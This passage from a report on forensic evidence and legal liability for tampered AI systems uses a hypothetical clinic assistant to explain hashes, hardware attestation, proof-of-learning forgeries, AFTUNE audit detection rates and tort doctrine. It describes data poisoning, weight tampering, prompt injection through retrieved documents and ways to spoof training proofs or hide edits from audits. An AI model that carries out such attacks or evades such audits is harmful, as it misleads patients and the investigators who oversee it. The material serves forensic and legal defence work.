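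Storing the content avoids this problem but does not show that the content was clean. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can insert false text minutes before an article is copied. The text stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on the number of edits. A hash of the snapshot would confirm only that the poisoned text matches the official version.

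In the clinic case, A would do best to keep the text it trained on and log a hash of every document before training. If A could keep only the hashes, nobody could search them for false medical advice. But if an investigator found a suspicious page in a public archive, A could test whether exactly that text was in its data. A could also use the logged hashes to answer an accusation that it had cleaned up the data after the patient's injury. The hashes would not show that A had trained the model on the documents it listed.

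### Hardware attestation

The hash of a stored file also does not show which model answered the patient, because C could store the correct file and run a different one. Hardware attestation addresses this problem with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the server's operator cannot alter. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs the result with a key that only the hardware holds. If that program also checks the hash of the weights and signs each reply, an expert can trace the patient's reply to a particular model.

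This evidence holds even against an operator or intruder who controls everything else on the server. It requires trusting the chip's maker, and a flaw in the protected area would undermine it. It also doesn't show whether the weights were poisoned, because the protected program would process a hostile document like any other.

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, uses attestation to decide who may run a model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that a customer's server gets access to confidential weights only if it proves that it is running approved software. This check is meant to protect the developer's secrets, but it could also help establish where the weights went. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence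 and no real chips.

Protected memory is limited, and running a whole training run inside it is slow. The test machine in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 16 gigabytes of protected memory, too little for the language models studied. A small image model did fit, but training it took 210.7 seconds inside protected memory, compared with 6.8 seconds outside.

### Proof-of-learning

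Other methods try to prove that a stated training run produced the weights. In the scheme that *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier takes one set of saved weights, repeats the next n steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved set:

‖W′(t+n) − W(t+n)‖ ≤ δ

W′ is the verifier's result, W is the trainer's, and δ allows for small differences between computers. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only some of them.

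A dishonest trainer can exploit the allowance δ. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a trainer who already has the final weights, invents the earlier ones, and makes small changes to the training examples until each invented set of weights appears to lead to the next. The false record passes verification and takes less computation to make than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reviews a variant in which the trainer trains honestly for a few steps and then constructs data that produces a single jump to the final weights.

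Someone could use these forgeries to give a poisoned model an innocent-looking training history. But the scheme was designed mainly to prove that a trainer had done the work, and its definition of dishonest spoofing covers only methods that need less computation than honest training. An attacker who poisons the data and carries out the full training run doesn't need to forge a proof, because the run produces a genuine one.

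### Auditable fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues address a narrower problem. Suppose B had hired a cloud company to fine-tune A's model and run the assistant. Their system, AFTUNE, would let B check the company's work without seeing the weights. They assume that the company may be dishonest or compromised by an attacker, and that it controls everything outside the trusted execution environment. B relies on the protected hardware, its own training data, and a hash of the base model that the company published before B hired it.

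1. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps.
2. During training, the company stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends B their hashes.
3. Afterwards, B chooses blocks to check. The protected hardware compares the stored numbers with the hashes and repeats the calculation for those blocks.

Neighbouring blocks share their boundary numbers, so the checks form a chain back to the base model and B's data. The company must commit to the hashes before it knows which blocks B will check. If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and B checked 10 at random, B would have about a 65 per cent chance of catching it.

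Tampering confined to a small share of the weights is harder to detect. Jin and colleagues calculated that if an attacker changes 10 per cent of the weights at one step, checking half of all blocks gives a 50 or 75 per cent chance of detection, depending on block size. Han and colleagues planted false medical facts by editing about 1 per cent of the weights. An edit that small might fall within a single block, and B would then have to check every block to be sure of finding it.

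The ranges in the table reflect different block sizes.

| Cost of AFTUNE | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Storage for 2,048 training examples | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one training block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |
| Extra time for each reply | 4–14% | 7–15% |
| Storage for each reply | 0.8–3.8 MB | 0.9–3.2 MB |
| Time to check one reply | 6–13 seconds | 18–27 seconds |

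The training figures come from a simple training method. With AdamW, which is more common, the extra time for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21 to 33 per cent at the same block size. AFTUNE still needs far less computing time than zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. Jin and colleagues cite one such system that took up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

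Checking replies requires more precise arithmetic than checking training. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, ordinary rounding differences were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. A dishonest company could hide such changes among the rounding differences, though it would have little time to calculate the changes while the user waited. The researchers therefore recommend float32, which uses twice as many bits per number. Their experiments used bfloat16 by default, so checks reliable enough for a court might cost more than the table shows.

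If every block passed, B would have strong evidence that the cloud company had trained the assistant as agreed. B would have no such evidence about A's base model or B's own fine-tuning examples, because AFTUNE treats both as trusted. If either was already poisoned, the company could do its work honestly, pass a complete audit and still deliver an assistant that gave the patient the planted advice.

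## Preserving AI evidence and presenting it in court

Hashes, logs and stored training data help a court only if someone saves them before they disappear and can later account for how they were handled. Investigators of ordinary computer crime have established procedures for this, but AI systems produce kinds of evidence that those procedures don't cover.

### The general standards for digital evidence

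Four documents set out much of the established practice for handling digital evidence. RFC 3227, guidelines from the internet's main technical standards body, advises investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first, for example by copying a computer's memory before its disk. NIST SP 800-86, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers collection, examination, analysis and reporting. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers identifying, collecting and preserving digital evidence, and ISO/IEC 27043 covers the whole investigation, including preparations before an incident.

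An investigator identifies which devices and files may hold evidence, copies them without changing them, keeps the copies safe and analyses them by methods that another expert could repeat. The investigator also documents the chain of custody, the record of who held each item, when, and what they did to it. Suppose an expert copies C's log on 12 October, calculates the copy's hash and gives the copy to the patient's lawyer. If the hash is the same at trial, nobody has altered the copy since 12 October. But the hash can't show whether someone at C edited the log between 9 September, when the patient received the advice, and 12 October.

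Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, consider these standards a useful foundation. The standards already cover short-lived evidence and evidence spread over several places, but they don't describe in detail how to handle weights, training data, prompts or retrieved documents. They also work best for evidence that stays the same. An expert can examine a copied disk as often as necessary, but when investigating an AI system may have to rely on a model that another company holds, that has changed since the incident, and that can give different answers to the same question.

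### What each investigator can reach

In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun published a process model that divides an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. For each phase, it sets out what is possible with white-, grey- and black-box access. They organise the work by access rather than by type of AI system because access determines what an investigator can collect and therefore conclude.

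In their invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, with white-box access, links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm, with grey-box access, shows that a suspicious document in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator has only black-box access and learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can show a pattern of harmful answers but can't tell whether the cause was in the model or its inputs, so its confidence is low.

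These grades are illustrative and aren't based on measurements of how often each kind of investigator is right. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat white-box techniques, such as data attribution and weight comparison, as indicators rather than automatic proof. The grades also don't reflect that the party with white-box access is usually the developer, which may be a defendant. If A reported that its own training data was clean, a court would have good reason to want an independent expert to examine the same data.

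In real cases, a party often has some kinds of access but not others. B has its own fine-tuning data and A's weights but not A's training data, so it could compare two versions of the model but couldn't search for poisoned web pages.

### The order in which AI evidence disappears

Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the advice in RFC 3227 into a nine-step order of volatility, from the evidence that vanishes fastest to that which lasts longest. The right-hand column applies this order to the clinic case, assuming C runs the assistant on its own server.

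| Step | Evidence | Who could save it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chips | C, but only with special recording tools already in place |
| 2 | Everything the model read before replying, including retrieved text | C, if its software logs it |
| 3 | Messages in transit between the assistant and other systems | C, if it was capturing network traffic at the time |
| 4 | The server's ordinary memory | C, until the server restarts or reuses the memory |
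| 5 | Logs of requests and replies | C, if it had switched logging on |
| 6 | The document collection | C, by taking a snapshot before it changes |
| 7 | Saved records of the assistant's actions and its long-term memory | C, if the software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights and earlier saved versions of them | A and B |
| 9 | Training data and records of how the model was made | A for pre-training, B for fine-tuning |

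A hidden instruction from a hostile document would normally disappear with step 2 once the assistant replied, but the document itself might remain at step 6 for a while.

Evidence of poisoning lasts much longer, but it is found at step 9, and A holds most of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion", meaning that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest to reach for the people it first affected. The patient can save a screenshot of the conversation, but must rely on a company they may be about to sue to provide almost all the other evidence.

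The order applies when nobody interferes, but a company's retention practices can change it. B might keep its logs for years but delete the model file it received from A within a week, even though weights rank as more durable than logs. An investigator should therefore ask each company early on what it deletes automatically and when.

In their position paper, Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has yet tested it on a body of real investigations. An expert who followed it could explain to a court why they collected the log before the weights, but could not say how often the workflow leads to the right answer.

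### Why repeating the question may fail

The most obvious test is to ask the assistant the patient's question again, but the answer may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to tampering.

Chance is one of them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them at random. Suppose the assistant gives the dangerous reply 3 per cent of the time. If an expert asks the question 50 times, the probability of never seeing that reply is:

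0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The expert would need 99 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Saving the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, helps only if the expert uses the same model, settings and input.

An expert who tests the assistant later may not be testing the same model. If a company reaches the model over the internet, the provider can update or retire it without telling anyone, or send different requests to different models. In the clinic case, C has its own copy, but B might have supplied an update in late September that C installed automatically. The retrieval store may have changed as well. If a corrected guideline was added to C's collection on 20 September, an expert who asked the question in October would be testing the assistant with that guideline.

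An expert with a snapshot of the collection could ask the question several hundred times with the suspect document in the collection and several hundred times without it. If the dangerous reply became much rarer without the document, that would be good evidence that the document contributed, even if nobody could reproduce the patient's exact reply.

To deal with silent changes, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed reply and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving software that produced it. Model signing and hardware attestation supply parts of this link. With full attestation of the 9 September reply, an expert could establish which model answered the patient and whether the model available in October was the same one. An outside investigator otherwise has to assume that the two are the same.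 Attestation would not make a random process repeatable. It would also record only which version of the collection C was using, not its contents, so C would still have to keep a copy of that version.

### The American rules of evidence

If an American federal court heard the clinic case, the Federal Rules of Evidence would govern what the experts could present. These rules treat authenticity and reliability separately.

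To authenticate an item under Rule 901, a party must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902 lists items that a party can authenticate without calling a witness, including records generated by an electronic process (Rule 902(13)) and data copied from a device or file (Rule 902(14)). In both cases, a qualified person signs a certificate, and the other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

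Rule 702 sets a stricter standard for expert testimony. The party calling the expert must satisfy the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes the threshold for authenticity as significantly lower than the one for reliability.

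A hash should be the easiest evidence to present. B's expert could certify under Rule 902(14) that the model file before the court is identical to the one on B's server, because both have the hash e902. The certification would not show where the file came from. To prove a mismatch, B would also need evidence that A published the hash 7c1e on 3 March, perhaps a certified record from a public log. An expert would then have to explain, under Rule 702, why an attack is more likely to have caused the mismatch than a change of file format.

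C could authenticate its log under Rule 902(13) with a certificate from someone who knows how the logging software works. The patient could still object that the log is unreliable. They might show that the software recorded only the titles of retrieved documents, or that an administrator could delete entries without leaving a trace. C's argument that no hostile document reached the assistant depends on the log being complete, which is a much stronger claim than that it is genuine.

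A data-attribution result is the hardest to get admitted, because it is an expert's inference and has to satisfy every part of Rule 702. Suppose the patient's expert ranks B's fine-tuning examples and blames a group of false medical statements. B could attack the testimony at several points:

- The expert may have searched only the part of the data that B happened to keep.
- The method may have worked in tests where all the poisoned examples shared one trigger, which might not be so here.
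- A different measure of the assistant's behaviour might have produced a different ranking, as it did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. If the expert chose the measure after seeing the results, the judge could doubt that they had applied the method reliably.
- A low false positive rate can conceal the fact that most of the flagged examples are innocent, as it did in the tests of CodeTracer.

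The expert's best answer is to retrain the assistant without the examples blamed for the dangerous advice, a test that B's expert could repeat. If the advice then became rarer, evidence tracing it to those examples in B's fine-tuning set would have a reasonable chance of being admitted. A ranking of A's pre-training documents would be much harder to defend, because repeating pre-training without the blamed documents would usually cost too much.

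### The stalled rule on AI-generated evidence

Some tracing methods, such as CodeTracer, use AI. If an expert uses such a tool, Rule 702 applies to the expert's reasoning, including the choice of tool. But suppose C's office manager runs a commercial scanner on the document collection and brings the court a printout that labels one document as poisoned. The manager isn't testifying as an expert and may not know how the scanner works. According to Furman, the committee's view is that Rule 702 does not clearly apply here.

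The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, would have applied the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters found that term too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to go ahead for now and agreed on a narrower draft for further study. This draft covers only AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

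Based on the draft's explanatory note, a judge might ask whether anyone had validated C's scanner in similar circumstances, whether others could reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. If nobody could explain how the scanner reached its result, the court should usually exclude the printout, though studies showing a low error rate might overcome the problem.

Courts cannot apply Rule 707 yet and may never be able to. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes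 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to use the hearsay rule instead. Under that rule, witnesses generally can't repeat another person's statement to prove that it was true. Bellin would extend the rule, with its many exceptions, to statements by AI systems. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with a machine. Bellin thinks the hearsay framework is well suited to separating AI statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude.

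Neither proposal should keep out the assistant's reply to the patient, because the patient offers it to show what advice the assistant gave, not to prove that it was safe to wait at home.

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) for "deepfakes", meaning evidence fabricated with generative AI. If A claimed that C had used a language model to invent its log, A would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that C had done so. C would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. The draft would not cover a log edited by hand, which would have to meet only the ordinary low threshold of Rule 901. The committee sees no need for the change at present. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported dealing with deepfake issues.

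### European duties to keep logs and report incidents

Rules of evidence are of little use if nobody kept the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires companies to create some, but only for "high-risk" systems, and most of these duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, after technical standards and national supervision had fallen behind schedule. The new start dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

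| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
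| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them | 2 August 2026 |

The clinic's assistant could belong to either group. The list of sensitive uses includes emergency patient triage, but the assistant might also be a medical device, which the National Law Review places among the products with the later date. Both dates fall after the patient's injury in September 2026, so C had no duty under these articles to keep a log at that time.

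Even after the duties begin, a compliant log may not be enough. Article 12 requires records that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. It does not expressly require the full text of everything the model read, so a log could list the retrieved documents by title and omit the hidden instruction in one of them. Six months is also short compared with the years that injured people usually have to bring a claim. A patient who waited seven months to see a lawyer might find that C had lawfully deleted the log.

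Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, does not postpone it. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A provider could plausibly argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. After the July amendment, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73.

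Once the duty takes practical effect, providers will have two days to report widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. The provider must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This would stop B from quietly replacing the assistant's weights and losing the version that had advised the patient. If the assistant were a medical device, however, Article 73 would require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because makers of medical devices already report injuries under separate rules.

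A has different duties as the developer of a general-purpose model. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains that such developers must document certain information for the authorities or for companies that build on their models, and must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Act exempts many openly licensed models from the documentation duty but not from the summary. The patient's expert could learn from the summary that A had used a particular public archive and start looking there, but the summary would not identify a few hundred poisoned pages.

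### California's duty to report altered weights

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with tampering more directly. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include stealing a model's weights, or accessing or modifying them without authorisation, when this results in death or bodily injury.

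A change to the weights on A's download page would probably meet the definition if A's model were large enough and the patient's loss included a physical injury. A's report would then be dated evidence that A knew of the change. Poisoned training data fits the definition less well, because A itself would have produced the weights in an authorised training run. A hostile document at C would not fit, because it doesn't change the weights. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so the patient would have to ask the court to order A to produce its report, and might never see it.

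## When an attacker's act relieves the developer or deployer of liability

If the evidence shows that someone tampered with the clinic's assistant, A, B and C can each argue that only the attacker should be liable for the patient's loss. In a negligence claim, whether this argument succeeds depends mostly on what the company making it did wrong.

### The American rules

The patient first has to prove that the company's carelessness was a factual cause of the loss. An attack doesn't rule this out, because a loss can have several factual causes. If B would have caught an altered file by comparing two hashes, B's failure to compare them and the attacker's change to the file both caused the loss. But if the attacker would have got past any reasonable precaution, the company's carelessness made no difference, so the claim fails and the court doesn't need to consider superseding causes.

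The rules on legal cause come largely from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. A court is free to adopt them or not. Two sections of the Restatement (Second), published in 1965, cover crimes by outsiders:

- Under section 448, a third person's crime or intentional wrong is a superseding cause even if the defendant's negligence gave that person the opportunity. The exception is a defendant who realised, or should have realised, that it was likely to create such an opportunity and that someone might take it.
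- Under section 449, if the likelihood of a third person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime.

Under Section 449, a defendant who had a duty to guard against an act and failed to do so can't escape liability because someone else committed that act. Suppose a guard leaves a warehouse unlocked and a thief empties it. The duty to lock up exists because of thieves, so if the theft excused the guard, the guard would never be liable for the harm the duty is meant to prevent. Similarly, a developer that lets every employee edit its released weights can't use an unauthorised edit as its excuse, because restricting access is meant to stop such edits.

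The section helps a claimant only if their complaint concerns the risk that led to the harm. If C's only mistake was to run the assistant on an old server that often crashed, C would not be liable for harm caused by a hostile document, because the document has nothing to do with that mistake.

The 2010 volume of the Restatement (Third) reaches similar results more simply. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. When an independent act also caused the harm, section 34 limits the defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. The court compares the harm with those risks and does not have to decide whether the attacker's act was powerful enough to displace the defendant's.

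In California, a judge would explain the defence to the jury using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433* (2025), a standard instruction. The defendant has to prove that:

1. a third party committed an intentional or criminal act, if the parties dispute this;
2. the act came after the defendant's own conduct;
3. the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation it had created to commit this type of act.

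A company that only suspects an attack therefore can't use the defence. If it proves all three points, it owes nothing, because this instruction does not divide the loss between the wrongdoers.

The second point matters for AI because some attacks come before the defendant's carelessness. If someone planted false medical text in January and A failed to screen it out in February, the attacker acted before A. To use the defence, A would have to argue that its own mistake came before the attack, perhaps in how it designed its data collection.

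Judges have disagreed about how generously to read the third point. The Judicial Council quotes a 1993 decision that criminal conduct will ordinarily supersede earlier negligence. It also quotes a 1979 decision that the old rule that a crime automatically supersedes negligence had lost its "dogmatic rigidity". Under the 1979 decision, a crime is still a superseding cause unless it involves a particular, foreseeable hazard to a foreseeable class of people.

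*Landeros v. Flood* (1976), which the Council also quotes, is useful for medical cases. Doctors allegedly failed to recognise that a small child's injuries came from abuse and sent her home, where she was abused again. The California Supreme Court let the claim proceed because further abuse could be the hazard that made the failure negligent. The parents' violence was a separate act from the doctors' alleged mistake, but the doctors' care was supposed to protect the child from that violence.

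### Poisoned capsules

Courts had to deal with tampering by strangers long before AI. In 1982, someone killed several people in the Chicago area by putting cyanide in Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then required packaging that would show signs of tampering. McNeil, which made Tylenol, used a glued box, a shrink seal around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle.

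In February 1986, Diane Elsroth died of cyanide poisoning after taking two capsules from a box that her boyfriend's mother had bought at an A&P supermarket in New York State. The packaging looked intact. Nobody found the killer, who had most likely bought or stolen the box, poisoned the capsules, resealed the packaging and put the box on A&P's shelf.

Her estate argued that the Chicago murders had made the tampering foreseeable. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal trial court applying New York law ruled for the shop, A&P, and the manufacturer without a trial. It held that A&P had no duty to prevent an unknown person from tampering with goods somewhere else. Nobody had suggested a practical precaution short of ending over-the-counter sales, and the argument for ending them would also have forced shops to put vegetables and cereals behind the counter.

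The claim against McNeil failed because the court found no common-law duty to design drugs to anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering. The court also considered that the product would have been reasonable even if such a duty existed. The FDA had concluded that tamper-proof packaging was impossible, and the estate offered no evidence of a better design. Solid tablets would have been harder to poison than capsules, but the estate couldn't show that such a skilled tamperer would have failed with them.

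The defendants won because they had no duty to do more and there was no evidence of a better design, so the court did not need to rely on the doctrine of superseding cause. Foreseeable tampering was not enough to make anyone liable. A patient who argues mainly that AI companies knew about poisoning may therefore lose.

But the court indicated that the result might have been different on other facts. It said it could have understood the complaint about the packaging if McNeil had only glued the box shut. It also accepted that a shop might have to deter tampering on its premises, for instance with guards or cameras, but there was no evidence that this tampering had happened there.

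It mattered most to the court that A&P had no practical way to find one bottle of poisoned capsules. B, however, could have detected the altered weights in minutes by comparing the file's hash with the one A published. A developer that released weights without a hash or signature would be closer to a drug company whose only protection against tampering was gluing the box shut.

Poisoned training data resembles the tampering in *Elsroth* in that no known screening method catches all of it. But the poisoned text enters A's model while A is making it, whereas the cyanide entered the capsules after they had left McNeil's control. A is more like a drug company that bought a contaminated ingredient and put it in every bottle. The harm can also be more widespread than in *Elsroth*, because one poisoned model can give the same bad advice to patients at every clinic that uses it, and a court can expect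 a company to spend more on prevention when the expected harm is greater.

In the case of the hostile document, C's collection resembles the shop's own premises. C decides who can add documents to it, so *Elsroth* protects C less than it protected A&P.

### Stolen employee data

A more recent decision, about the loss of employees' data by the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, was more favourable to claimants. UPMC required its employees to supply their social security numbers, bank details and tax information. The employees alleged that thieves took the data of all 62,000 current and former staff from UPMC's computers and used some of it to file fraudulent tax returns. They also alleged that UPMC had not properly encrypted the data and lacked adequate firewalls and login controls.

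The trial court dismissed the negligence claim. It feared hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits, saw no accepted standard for judging data security, and noted that a company whose data is stolen is also a victim. An intermediate court upheld the dismissal, but the state's highest court revived the claim in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). It held that an employer who stores sensitive employee data on an internet-connected computer has a duty to use reasonable care to protect that data.

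The court also rejected the argument that the thieves' crime relieved UPMC of liability, because UPMC's own alleged conduct had created the risk of a breach (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2018). The court's test, much like section 448's, was whether the defendant realised, or should have realised, that a third party was likely to exploit the situation. Midpage's *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC* traces this test to a 1977 Pennsylvania case.

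The case had not reached trial, so the court had to assume the employees' allegations were true. It decided that a crime by hackers does not automatically defeat the claim. It did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

*Dittman* fits a careless deployer best. C invites patients to rely on its assistant much as UPMC required its staff to hand over their data, and both organisations control the computers an attacker would have to reach. The case fits A less well because A has no dealings with the patient and, if it publishes its weights for anyone to download, may never learn that the clinic exists. A court could still reason that A created a risk by training on text from strangers and releasing the model, but that would extend *Dittman* well beyond the relationship between an employer and its staff.

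The precautions also differ in how well established they are. Encryption and firewalls were familiar in 2014, when the employees sued, and hash checks are just as familiar now. But there is no comparable consensus on how to screen billions of documents for false medical statements, so the trial court's worry about missing standards would matter more in a poisoning case than it did in *Dittman*.

### English law and the knife maker

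English judges ask whether a later act broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery from it. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against. The English rule resembles section 449.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce uses a less demanding comparison, to a knife manufacturer, in its Legal Statement of 7 July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the manufacturer presumably knows some people will use its knives for crime. It is still not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. The taskforce thinks the same usually applies when a bad actor misuses AI.

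Its two exceptions are for AI that was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, and for misuse that the company could and should have prevented. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce adds that the more general-purpose the AI is, the more extreme the circumstances must be before the company is liable. This favours A, with its general-purpose model, over B, which sells a product for one sensitive task.

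A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a related route, in which a company is liable for a third party's misuse because it created a "source of danger". The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that this could apply to a developer that releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing it can cause certain harms if misused, but expects such cases to be rare. The English courts have shown some willingness to hear ambitious claims of this kind. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a man died breaking up a ship in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that a shipbroker owed him a duty of care, because it had sold the ship knowing it was likely to end up in yards with dangerous working practices.

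A&O Shearman doubts that the knife comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model can do far more serious and widespread harm than misuse of a knife. The firm still expects liability to be rare, because English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indefinite class of people.

The comparison also fits the clinic poorly because someone who commits a stabbing misuses a sound knife. The clinic's patient used the assistant properly and got bad advice because someone had interfered with it. A closer comparison would be a vandal who loosens knife blades in a shop's storeroom, so that a customer is cut while chopping onions.

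A vandal who loosens the blades in a shop's storeroom acts as independently as a customer who stabs someone, so the two cases look alike on causation alone. But a customer can reasonably expect a shop to lock its storeroom and notice loose blades, while nobody expects a knife maker to supervise its customers. The exception for preventable misuse should therefore be easier to satisfy in a tampering case, because the companies controlled the files or documents that the attacker changed.

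Prompt injection falls between misuse and tampering with the product. The attacker exploits an unaltered model, as in misuse, but the victim is someone else who is using the system correctly, so B's design matters. If B built the assistant so that it would follow instructions in any document it retrieved, the attacker exploited a weakness that was already in the product when B sold it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce limits its Statement to "non-deliberate" AI harms. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the Statement's question as when people who did not set out to cause harm may be liable. On that reading, the Statement covers a careless company even if an attacker deliberately sabotaged the model.

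### How specific the foreseeable attack must be

Courts in both legal systems ask what the company could have foreseen, and the answer depends on how specifically they describe the attack. Before A released its model in March 2026, Carlini and colleagues had shown how to poison large web datasets, and Souly and colleagues had planted a backdoor with 250 documents. A could therefore foresee that someone might plant harmful text in its training data, but not that a particular person would post false statements about a particular set of symptoms and that these would reach a patient through a product B had not yet built.

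The courts in *Dittman* disagreed about how specific the foreseeable threat must be. The intermediate court accepted that data breaches are generally foreseeable but, according to the law firm White and Williams, gave weight to the lack of any sign that UPMC knew of a specific threat or security flaw. Pennsylvania's highest court required less. California's instruction also favours a broad description of the attacker's act, since it refers to the "type of act", although defendants can point to the 1979 decision's reference to a "particular" hazard.

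Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that for liability it should be enough that the harm came from the general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce. She is concerned with alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Experts constantly warn about such failures, but nobody can predict which one will occur. If courts required a specific prediction, companies could use this unpredictability to escape liability altogether.

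The argument applies fairly well to poisoning, because developers that crawl the web know they are collecting text from strangers. Lior doesn't make this argument herself. Her category of "misuse" covers AI that works as planned for creators with malicious intentions, so it excludes an outsider who attacks an honest company.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives another reason for reading foreseeability broadly. He argues that AI is opaque and unpredictable partly because of developers' "abstraction choices", such as putting accuracy ahead of interpretability, and that a developer should not benefit from unpredictability it built in. He would therefore have courts treat physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. Courts would still examine the detailed facts when deciding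 whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was the legal cause of the injury.

This would help the patient most against A, because A has no relationship with the clinic and duty is therefore the hardest element to prove. But Abungu limits his proposal to personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, and an assistant that only answers patients' questions might not qualify. His reasoning is also more convincing when an attack exploits a design choice, such as letting a model take instructions from the documents it reads, than when a stranger changes a file on its way to B. Even then, the lack of any check on that file would be a design choice.

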